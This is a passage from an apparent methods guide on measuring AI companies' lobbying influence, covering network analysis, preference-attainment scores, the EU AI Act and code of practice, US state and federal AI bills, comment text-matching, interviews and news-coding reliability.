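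Researchers should analyse jobs, grants, seats and lobbying contracts separately before combining them, because an organisation that looks marginal on one kind of tie may be central on another. In the Supreme Court network, which links groups that sign briefs together, the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the most powerful business lobbies in Washington, scored −0.2032. The lowest possible score, for a group that never signed a brief with anyone, was −0.2053. Yet the Chamber had endorsed 67 of the bills in the study, more than all but three other groups. It scored low because it seldom shares briefs with well-connected groups, and a map based on lobbying contracts or campaign money would probably place it much nearer the centre.

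Some patterns that look meaningful arise only because a few nodes have many ties. In LobbyView, about 20% of lobbying firms earn 80% of the income, and a firm's chance of attracting a new client rises in proportion to the number of clients it already has. Two AI companies may therefore share a lobbying firm simply because it is popular. To check for this, researchers compare the real network with random ones in which every node keeps its degree, or number of ties. They create these networks by cutting each tie in half and rejoining the halves at random, repeating the process many times.

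Kim and Kunisky did this and found that interest groups concentrated on fewer communities in the real network than in the random ones, so the communities were not just a by-product of some groups being very active. The five bodies in a line would fail the same check. Only seven networks keep each body's degree and never tie the same pair twice. Company A is in the middle of a line in two of them, so it would get its top score 29% of the time by chance.

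The last check is to remove ties, singly and in random batches, and see whether the same organisations still rank highest. This shows how much the ranking depends on a few records, but it can understate the effect of undisclosed ties, which are unlikely to be missing at random. Executives' private conversations and direct corporate gifts to think tanks are largely absent from public records, and both may matter more than an average tie. Researchers should therefore also add plausible hidden ties and report the smallest number that displaces the apparent broker, which is one in the five-body example.

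## Comparing policy texts with what companies asked for

A network map can show how a company might have reached a lawmaker, but not whether the law then changed as the company wanted. To find that out, researchers compare the policy before and after the lobbying with the company's requests. They can do this for AI even without a regulator, because many drafts, company letters and leaked papers are public.

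### A score and its reference point

The usual measure is preference attainment, or how close an outcome comes to what a group wanted:

S = |R − P| − |O − P|

- R is the reference point, the policy from which the researcher measures any gain or loss.
- P is the group's ideal policy.
- O is the outcome.

A positive score means the outcome is closer to the group's ideal than the reference point was. Dür describes a study by Schneider and Baltz that scored interest groups in four countries on 15 European Commission proposals. The reference point was the lead ministry's initial position in each country, and the outcome was the country's final position.

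Suppose researchers rate AI laws for strictness from 0 (no law) to 100. A company's ideal is 20, the first draft of a bill is at 70 and the final law is at 40. The draft is 50 points from the company's ideal and the final law is 20 points from it, so measured from the draft, the company gains 30. Having no law is also 20 points from the ideal, so measured from no law, the company gains 0. The table adds a safety group whose ideal is 80, and a guess at the law that would have passed without the company's lobbying.

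| Reference point | Company's score | Safety group's score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft (70) | +30 | −30 |
| No law (0) | 0 | +40 |
| Law without the company's lobbying (55, a guess) | +15 | −15 |

In many disputes about AI laws, both sides measure the change correctly but start from different baselines. A safety group can complain that the company gutted the bill, comparing the final law with the original draft, and the company can reply that it now faces rules it never had before, comparing the final law with what existed earlier.

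Only the last row measures the company's influence, and nobody can observe the 55. Researchers often use the first draft as a substitute. This can overstate the company's influence if the sponsor expects to bargain and starts with a stricter bill than she wants, or understate it if she fears the company and softens the bill before anyone sees it.

*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) compared several versions of the score using simulations and data on EU lobbying. Including a reversion point, the policy that applies if nothing passes, changed the assessments of success, but exactly how it was included made little difference.

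The score also can't distinguish a company whose lobbying changed the law from companies that only benefited from the change. Measured from the draft, a company whose ideal was 5 would also gain 30, because the law moved 30 points towards it. So would a company that wanted a weak law but never lobbied.

Dür discusses an alternative that compares groups in pairs and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the outcome. This penalises groups with extreme demands, even if they moved the policy a long way. In an analysis of the 1992 climate treaty talks, the method gave the United States a much lower influence score than the EU or Japan, and only a slightly higher one than the oil exporters.

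### The advantage of doing nothing

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the largest American study of who gets what they want from lobbying. Studies of lobbying often pick famous fights, which are rarely typical. The researchers instead asked lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently, which gave them a random sample of 98 issues, weighted towards those with the most lobbying. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

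Baumgartner and colleagues grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", whether or not those people worked together. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

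Defending existing policy was a much better predictor of success. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on about six in ten after four. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless. Well-funded sides tend to attract well-funded opponents, and rich groups often share a side with poor ones. In one campaign, telephone companies recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to oppose a 3% tax on calls and paid for the whole effort, but still lost. Large imbalances may also matter. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where the side seeking change had far more resources, and on one of the seven where the defenders of existing policy had far more. There are too few cases to settle the matter.

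Existing policy may also result from earlier lobbying. If an industry won a favourable rule in 1990, a study that began in 1999 would count the rule's survival as a success for the status quo and miss the industry's original victory.

Most policy proposals fail, a baseline that critics of the AI industry often leave out. A federal bill to regulate frontier models has to overcome the status quo, so its failure is weak evidence that companies blocked it. But companies that want Congress to override state AI laws are also asking for a change, so the status quo works against them.

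The baseline is only approximate because the sample leaned towards issues that involved Congress, while the president has made many of the recent decisions about frontier AI. An executive order can change policy without passing through both chambers and their committees.

### Groups that win without lobbying

*Lobbying and Policy Change* selected issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it could not show how groups fare when they don't lobby. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) surveyed leaders of interest groups in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic, including groups that lobbied little or not at all. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they hardly lobbied. Business groups and groups from economically important sectors reported the same on Covid policy.

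The study interprets this as structural power. That is plausible, but the survey measured what leaders thought they had achieved, and leaders of large organisations may simply be more satisfied with policy. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a group that already likes a policy has little reason to lobby. During the pandemic, governments also had an obvious public reason to keep large employers in business.

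A researcher who studies only the AI companies that sent letters will miss any company that officials protected without being asked. The researcher can check for this by scoring how much each company affected by a bill gains from it, including those that sent no letter. If the silent companies gain as much as the letter-writers, the letters probably made little difference.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, set no separate duties for general-purpose models. During 2022, national governments considered applying the act's strict rules for "high-risk" uses to these models, because customers might use them in those ways. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself (eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023).

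*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made the paper public and reported that the company was seeking weaker rules in Europe while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. A month earlier, Sam Altman had told Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The two positions are logically compatible, because someone could want licences for future models and still think GPT-3 harmless. But a researcher who inferred OpenAI's ideal policy from Altman's testimony alone would have thought it stricter than it was.

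The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave makers of foundation models a shorter list of duties instead of treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* concluded that OpenAI had succeeded, and noted that the company had encouraged lawmakers to create the separate category for foundation models.

OpenAI may deserve little of the credit. Microsoft and Google had already made the same argument, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had changed how legislators thought about these models. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the act had "evolved substantially" since then.

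Whether a company seems to have gained from a law depends on which earlier version the law is compared with. The EU's final AI Act of 2024 was a gain for OpenAI relative to the high-risk rules that governments discussed in 2022, but a loss relative to the Commission's 2021 draft, because it added duties specific to general-purpose models. The late push by France, Germany and Italy for self-regulation did not remove those duties.

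### The code of practice

The act left many details to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show they are meeting their duties. The Commission appointed 13 experts to write it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment. Because the experts published successive drafts, outsiders can see when each requirement changed.

The most disputed change concerned the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Early drafts included risks to fundamental rights. The third draft, dated 11 March in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), moved them to a secondary list. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected that this made assessing these risks voluntary, as well as the risks of child sexual abuse material and intimate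 images made without consent. The final code, in July 2025, lists four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and manipulation.

Companies had pressed for a weaker code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in Germany's lobby register, warned that the code risked making "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The German register publishes papers that lobbyists send to officials, so it is more useful for this kind of research than the EU and American registers, which don't record what lobbyists asked for.

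Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two groups behind the map of Brussels lobbying, concluded from interviews and lobby papers that technology companies had better access to the drafting than others and had weakened the result, according to Euronews (2025). The papers are good evidence of what companies wanted. They are weaker evidence of why the experts moved fundamental rights, for which there are at least three other explanations:

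- The drafters said that a model's developer cannot foresee every use, so companies that build products on the model should handle these risks, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* reports.
- The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. This may have reflected companies' wishes, but it was also pressure from an ally and trading partner.
- The Commission was trying to make Europe more competitive in AI, and a shorter code suited that aim.

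The industry did not get everything it wanted. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on a technology trade association's blog, still found overreach in the third draft. Meta refused to sign the final code, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than continued complaints are, because Meta gave up an easier way to show compliance. A company may keep complaining even when it is satisfied, to discourage new demands.

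IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* describes complaints about the process from both sides. To judge these complaints, a researcher could list every change between the second and third drafts and every written request, including those from civil society groups, then compare how often each kind of participant got what it asked for. A list of changes that Meta wanted and received would not be enough, because it would omit Meta's unsuccessful requests and any successful requests from other participants.

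### The delay to the AI Act

In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. But Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* cites an interview from earlier that year in which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, rather than regulation.

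The EU went ahead with the general-purpose rules on time, in August 2025, but later amended the act to delay the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

A researcher can score the outcome by the months of delay the companies won. For the first group of high-risk rules, they asked for 24 months and got 16, so the score is 16 out of 24. For general-purpose models they got no delay, so the score is zero. Averaging the two scores would describe neither result and would give them equal weight, even though the two sets of rules matter differently to Mistral, which builds general-purpose models, and Airbus, which mostly uses AI in its products.

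The delay could be due to late technical standards as well as the companies' letter. European standards bodies were behind in writing the standards that companies would use to comply, and the Commission gave this as a reason for waiting. A government with no sympathy for the industry might have postponed the rules too. If the late standards were the only reason, the EU would probably refuse a further delay once the standards are ready.

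### State laws in California and New York

American state bills provide better evidence for document tracing because legislatures publish each amended version and companies often publish their letters. The table lists the main changes to three bills on frontier models.

| Bill | Change | Company positions | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, August 2024 | Legislators dropped a new oversight body and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurs | Anthropic had asked for both changes | The cost of a new body; the need for votes |
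| SB 1047, September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured it; Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it | Newsom's objections to its design; opposition from members of Congress |
| SB 53, California, September 2025 | Legislators dropped mandatory outside audits before passing the bill | Industry groups opposed the bill; Anthropic endorsed it | The wish to avoid another veto |
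| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul secured lower fines and removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Industry groups opposed the original; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version | The wish to match California; federal threats against state AI laws |

The amendments to SB 1047 are the clearest case of influence in the table. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, requesting specific changes. In August the legislature made several amendments that closely matched these requests, and Wiener publicly credited Anthropic, while noting that the company had not got everything it asked for. Wiener had a reason to exaggerate Anthropic's role, though, because conceding to a respected developer made the bill look more reasonable to undecided colleagues.

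This was influence, but it is much harder to call it capture. Anthropic argued that the changes would keep the bill's safety benefits and avoid rigid rules in a young field. A critic would answer that the state should be able to act before a disaster happens. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires an account of the public interest that could settle this disagreement, and the drafts don't contain one.

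The veto is harder to interpret. It gave OpenAI the outcome it wanted, yet Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified. His stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of how they were used. This objection doesn't show whether he gave in to the companies, because he would want a reason that sounded independent either way.

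Newsom's later behaviour gives a little evidence about his motives. He asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This fits his claim that he objected to one bill and not to all regulation, but it also fits a preference for rules that the largest companies could accept.

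OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they met certain federal or European commitments. SB 53 granted a small part of this request by letting the state accept some federal standards for reporting incidents. The law was much lighter than SB 1047, but it still imposed a substantial new obligation and became a model for New York.

Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act brought it close to SB 53. They cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. New York kept some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California usually allows 15 days. That shorter deadline would be odd if Hochul had wanted only to please the industry or to match California. Perhaps she bargained with legislators who insisted on keeping something.

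### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies that lost in state legislatures could ask the federal government to override the result. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both urged the White House to support federal preemption of state AI laws. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those laws as part of a budget bill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly against the ban. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

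OpenAI and Google clearly lost on that proposal, but the vote does not show that Anthropic caused their defeat. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups also opposed the ban. Many senators who wanted some form of preemption may have disliked this version or joined the winning side once the result was obvious.

The companies did better with the president than with Congress. In December 2025, after Congress had again failed to agree, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from some states. This moved policy towards what OpenAI and Google had requested nine months earlier, though an order cannot cancel a state law. Trump's general opposition to regulation could explain the order even if the companies had requested nothing.

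In 2026 the proposals in Congress moved away from the companies' position. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, while the December bills leave stronger state laws in place. A study ending in December 2025 would have recorded a partial success for preemption, while a study of Congress alone would have recorded repeated failure. This is close to what one would expect from the 98-issue study when companies need a new statute.

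### What shared wording can show

Tracing a bill by hand takes weeks, but software can compare thousands of documents. The simpler of the two main methods looks for identical runs of words, which catches copying but misses paraphrases. The other turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. The study of company grants and public comments also compared lists of numbers, but those represented word choice. Comparing meaning finds paraphrases, but it also links people who merely hold similar views.

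Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, applied the second approach to the 2014–2019 parliament. They collected nearly 49,000 position papers from 2,558 lobby groups and compared them with members' speeches and amendments. Before the comparison, language models summarized the papers and speeches in a few sentences and described each amendment from the viewpoint of a lobbyist who wanted it.

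No list of true links existed to check the results against, so the researchers used retweets and published meetings between members and lobby groups. Their best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means roughly that, given one pair with a known tie and one without, the method ranked the pair with the tie higher 77% of the time. That is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but far too inaccurate to support an accusation against a particular member. Suresh and colleagues say that a link does not mean the lobby influenced the member, and they published only group-level results.

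Shared wording can show how text reached a law, but not what would have happened without the company's involvement. A legislator who already wants an exemption may copy a company's wording because the company's lawyers drafted it well. The company may also have copied the legislator, so researchers need the date of each document. Or both may have copied someone else. After Hochul's changes, New York's RAISE Act resembled California's SB 53, so a phrase in both the RAISE Act and a company's letter could have come from SB 53.

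Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a useful test. A researcher could look for phrases that appear in it and in one of the December bills, but in no earlier law or proposal. A long, unusual shared phrase would be good evidence that the drafters had read Anthropic's text. To show that the text changed their minds, the researcher would still need an earlier draft of the December bill with a different policy, or testimony from someone involved in the drafting.

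Text-matching is worst at finding deletions, which are often what companies most want. When legislators removed the audits from SB 53, they left no new words to compare with what companies had asked for. Suresh and colleagues excluded amendments that deleted whole articles, because their language models tended to invent explanations for those deletions. A study of corrosive capture that relied on matching words would miss some of the most important evidence.

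### Comments from the public and the agency's reply

Federal agencies that take public comments provide the best material for text-matching, since they often explain which comments they accepted. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. Software matched claims in the comments to provisions in the final rules. The final rule used wording taken directly from the comment in 10.8% of matches with modified provisions and 26% of matches with newly added ones.

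These are shares of matched pairs, so they do not mean that agencies adopt a quarter of all comments. Human reviewers confirmed about 80% of the cases that the software labelled as direct borrowing. When an agency replied that it agreed with a comment, the comment's wording appeared in the rule 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when the agency disagreed. Written agreement followed by matching wording is stronger evidence of influence than matching wording alone, though the agency might have planned the change anyway.

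A change in a rule is stronger evidence of a commenter's influence than an agency's attention to the comment. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments, especially those from well-resourced groups, to reject them in a way that will survive a court challenge.

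### Do companies flood AI agencies with evidence?

Companies may gain a subtler advantage by submitting so much technical material that officials and rival groups cannot keep up, which gives the companies control of the decision. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture." Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in AI policy. They gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal dockets (files for proposed rules or requests for information) and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

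| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, most often websites. Universities cited around eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and civil society groups, made more than half of all self-citations.

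This is good evidence against the simple claim that AI companies overwhelm agencies by citing more research than anyone else. Tran and colleagues go a little further and find "little support" for the idea that comments alone are a means to information capture. Their data aren't quite enough to show that, for several reasons.

Wagner's argument is about volume, which a comparison of equal-length comments leaves out. Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group, so they could still supply a great deal of material in total. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more than individual businesses did. A company may leave the legal and technical work to its association and send only a short letter itself.

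Citation counts are also a poor measure of the technical information companies provide. An AI developer can describe its own unpublished test results to an official without citing anything, and the official may have no other source for them. Such results are arguably the most valuable information a company has, but a citation count would not include them.

Spangher and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from different data. In their collection, 63% of industry comments focused mainly on economic costs and 67% of law firms' comments on legal questions, while individuals' concerns were scattered. They take this as support for Wagner, because agencies have to consider costs and defend their legal authority. But groups tend to write about what they know, so the pattern shows only that industry raises arguments agencies must answer.

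Neither study tested whether the information businesses provided moved AI policy towards what they wanted. Many of the dockets that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to any regulation, so there is no final text to compare with companies' requests. Researchers could record each company's requests now, before an agency publishes its first draft, and later check whether claims that only the company could verify changed the rule more often than claims that anyone could check.

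## Interviews, surveys and coded news reports

People who take part in a decision often know things that don't appear in filings, drafts or public comments. Researchers can interview them, survey the organisations involved, or search news reports for signs of industry pressure. These methods can reveal channels of influence that are not documented elsewhere, but they depend on what people noticed and were willing to mention.

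### What experts said in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of industry influence over US AI policy. The researchers held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. One was with a group, so more than 17 people took part.

Wei and colleagues looked for experts in AI policy through employers' websites, published lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer. Five were with academics and other researchers, six with people at advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with staff of European think tanks. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI, and they list no interviewee as an executive-branch official. The sample therefore lacked the two groups that would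 know most about the companies' dealings with the White House.

The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve, which companies and associations were involved, and what they wanted. He then showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which channels were missing and which were most relevant at the time.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
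|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to famous chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
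| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies commenting on a federal risk framework |

These numbers count interviews and do not measure how strong each channel was. An interviewee who thought agenda-setting decided everything counts the same as one who thought it mattered slightly. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted answers they would not have given unaided. Broad categories also have an advantage in the ranking. "Agenda-setting" covered anti-regulation arguments, voluntary safety commitments and the choice of metrics for measuring harm, and it might have ranked lower if split into three.

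Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. A finding of capture requires a benchmark for the public interest, and the interviewees did not agree on one, even though none of them came from the leading developers. Together they named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

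Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those said developers were not yet trying this because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason is now out of date. The low ranking of donations probably is too, since the interviews took place 18 months before Leading the Future launched, though one interviewee did predict that donations would become important.

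### Two very different samples of news

Birhane and colleagues looked for influence in news reports. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories, then read 100 articles and recorded 249 instances. The articles came from two samples, which gave very different results.

| | Articles the researchers had gathered | Reuters sample |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| How they chose them | At random from 100 that team members had come across and shared | By a search covering three periods between October 2023 and March 2025 |
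| Instances recorded | 79 | 170 |
| Articles with no capture | 0 | 11 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with the revolving door | 24% | 5% |

The first sample was meant to test whether the list of mechanisms worked. It consisted of 25 articles drawn at random from a collection about AI regulation that seven experts had discussed in weekly meetings over ten months. The collection deliberately concentrated on capture, so the sample was not representative of news about AI.

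The second sample was more systematic. The researchers searched Google News for articles about AI policy published around global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They kept only articles from Reuters, which they chose for its reliability, and only those with at least one word from a list in the headline. They then removed irrelevant articles by hand, which left 181, and sampled 75 of these.

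The lobbying percentages represent ten articles in the first sample and two in the second. Combining the samples would give 12%, a figure that depends mainly on how many articles came from each. The Reuters figure better reflects how often the agency reported lobbying in its AI policy coverage, but it is a poor measure of how much lobbying took place. By Public Citizen's count, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at some point in 2025. Reuters would have reported hardly any of their meetings, because routine meetings aren't newsworthy.

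News reports also favour the people journalists quote. In a 2024 analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, cited by Birhane and colleagues, Barakat found that 67% of quotes came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. A study that codes arguments in the news will therefore find many industry arguments, whether or not officials accepted them. The most common argument Birhane and colleagues found was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles they studied.

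Official hearing transcripts contain everything a witness said, not just what a journalist selected, but committees still choose the witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings from 2023 and 2024.

### How much should count as capture?

The 27 mechanisms include lobbying, political contributions and bribery. They also include breaking existing laws, interpreting laws in self-serving ways, exaggerating what a technology can do, and "playing victim", in which companies complain that rules are unfair. Another, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat the industry's positions while dismissing other views.

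Many of these would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may have broken the law, but it has not changed the law in its favour. A company that exaggerates its product's abilities may only be trying to sell it. An official who says that regulation stifles innovation may have believed it before any company made the argument.

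Birhane and colleagues include such a wide range of activities partly because, if companies repeatedly break or reinterpret the law and nobody stops them, their own practices can become the rules in effect. They also found that public arguments tended to appear alongside other mechanisms, with an average of 1.2 other mechanisms per argument, and concluded that campaigns to shape opinion often accompany quieter pressure on officials.

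The first argument has some support in the interviews. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI companies might copy Uber, which disrupted local taxi regulation and left the authorities to legalise its service afterwards. But a violation is evidence of capture only if industry influence helps explain why the authorities tolerated it. They may instead have lacked staff or still been investigating.

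The search probably also made legal disputes look more common than they were. Violations and contested interpretations of the law formed the largest category after public arguments, but a headline could qualify for the Reuters sample by containing "antitrust", "rule" or the name of one of several large technology companies. A story about a company accused of breaking competition law was therefore more likely to be included than one about a think tank's new donor.

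Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture". In their public summary, they report the 249 instances without that caveat or any mention of the two samples. They also describe all 100 articles as coming from around four major events, although they chose only the 75 Reuters articles on that basis.

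The 249 is best read as the number of times the coders found something on a broad list of worrying behaviour. It would be more useful for studying capture if the researchers had separately marked articles that reported a policy change and articles that gave evidence of a company causing one.

### When two coders disagree

Two members of the research team independently read each article and recorded its mechanisms. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35.

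Exact matches are hard to achieve when there are 27 options and an article can have several. But the coders' choices had no options in common for more than a third of the articles, even though the coders belonged to the team that had designed the list. Outsiders would probably have agreed less.

Some disagreements came from missed evidence, others from unclear definitions. For example, one coder, but not the other, classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as "economic coercion of government" because Mistral reportedly wanted closer ties with Berlin. The team then limited the category to explicit threats and dropped the label from this case.

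The coders discussed every disagreement and left out any mechanism for which one of them still found the evidence insufficient. This makes the final list more reliable than either coder's first attempt, but another pair might not arrive at the same list, and the count of 249 could easily have been noticeably different. Coding differences are unlikely to explain the gap in lobbying between the two samples because the gap is so wide.

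Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that allows for chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of articles on which the coders agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder finds lobbying in 10 of 100 articles. If they had picked those articles at random, they would still agree on about 82%, mostly articles in which neither recorded lobbying. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even with 90% agreement overall, the coders both found lobbying in only five articles, half of each coder's ten.

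Birhane and colleagues did not report kappa for each mechanism, so readers cannot tell which ones the coders identified consistently. Lobbying, for example, may have been easier to identify than "ethics washing". Wei and colleagues had two people code their interviews independently and describe agreement as very high, but give no figure. Readers can at least judge the problem from the published figures of 21, 44 and 35.

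### Three measures, three answers

Surveys can cover many more organisations than interviews. Oeri and colleagues compared reputations with results in Swiss energy policy and also asked organisations to rate their own influence, which gave them three measures for the same policy field.

| Measure | How they obtained it | With a larger political budget |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated influence | Each organisation rated itself on a six-point scale | Higher |
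| Reputation | They counted how many other respondents named the organisation as influential | Higher |
| Preference attainment | They compared its answers to government consultations with what parliament decided, on up to 44 points | Slightly lower |

Self-ratings and reputations agreed modestly, but neither was a good guide to preference attainment, and reputation showed no common trend with it. A researcher who used self-ratings or reputations would conclude that larger budgets increase influence, while one who used only preference attainment might conclude that they reduce it. The negative effect was small, about one percentage point for each step up a seven-step budget scale.

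Preference attainment can give the wrong answer even though it uses documents. Rich organisations may have shaped the bills before the government opened its consultations. Parliament could then only take away what they had already won, so they would seem to have done badly. Survey respondents could take that earlier influence into account.

Measuring influence by reputation works poorly for less prominent organisations. Respondents named one organisation 118 times, but more than half of the organisations received no mentions, so the measure could not rank them. A similar survey on US AI policy would probably produce many mentions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, and most of the 1,024 clients in Public Citizen's count would score zero, including any that had quietly obtained a valuable exemption.

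Visible activities may also bring more credit than they deserve. In the Swiss data, appearing in newspapers and on television helped explain why organisations with more money had stronger reputations. Serving on official groups that drafted legislation did not, though it helped explain why those organisations rated themselves as more influential. Peers can see a television interview more easily than a drafting session. The contrast is only suggestive, because the media result for self-ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

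### Lobbyists' view of their own success

Participants know what they did but don't always know whether it worked. Lyons, McKay and Reifler compared the claims of 776 US lobbyists with what happened to the policies they had worked on in *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*. They used older interviews about 77 proposals in agriculture, health, energy and labour. Each lobbyist had discussed up to five proposals and said whether the client or employer had achieved all, most, about half, few or none of its objectives.

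Lobbyists on the losing side still said in 32% of their answers that their client or employer had achieved most or all of its objectives, while those on the winning side said in 17% of theirs that it had achieved few or none. Not all of this is self-deception, because a lobbyist may oppose a bill that passes but win an exemption from it, or support a bill that passes without the clause that mattered most to the client.

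Lyons and colleagues therefore also compared each lobbyist with others on the same side of the same issue. Those with higher incomes, experience in Congress or a home in the Washington area tended to claim more success than their allies, while lobbyists for public interest groups tended to claim less. Some of the difference could be accurate, because well-connected lobbyists may have achieved more for their clients. But the pattern suggests that a technology company and a charity may judge their own influence by different standards, so comparing their accounts could be misleading.

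People also have reasons to exaggerate their opponents' power. Dür describes campaign groups complaining that business dominates European trade policy, and business lobbyists complaining about the power of campaign groups. At least one side must be wrong, and each may gain sympathy by looking weak.

Expert observers have less at stake, but they tend to rely on the same well-known cases. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up Cédric O and Mistral, a case widely covered in the press. The news articles that Birhane and colleagues coded include one French example of the revolving door, presumably the same case. If so, the three mentions are not three separate pieces of evidence that O changed French policy.

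A general question about influence adds to the problem, because respondents have to average across many decisions and may think mainly of a famous one. In *Are You Influential?*, Pedersen and Binderkrantz asked British and Danish groups separately about setting the agenda, dealing with the administration and changing bills in parliament. They acknowledge that self-ratings may still be biased, but say the ratings could reveal less formal kinds of influence.

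### Finding channels that no register covers

Interviews are most useful for identifying which channels of influence to study. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described several that would be hard or impossible to find in lobbying filings.

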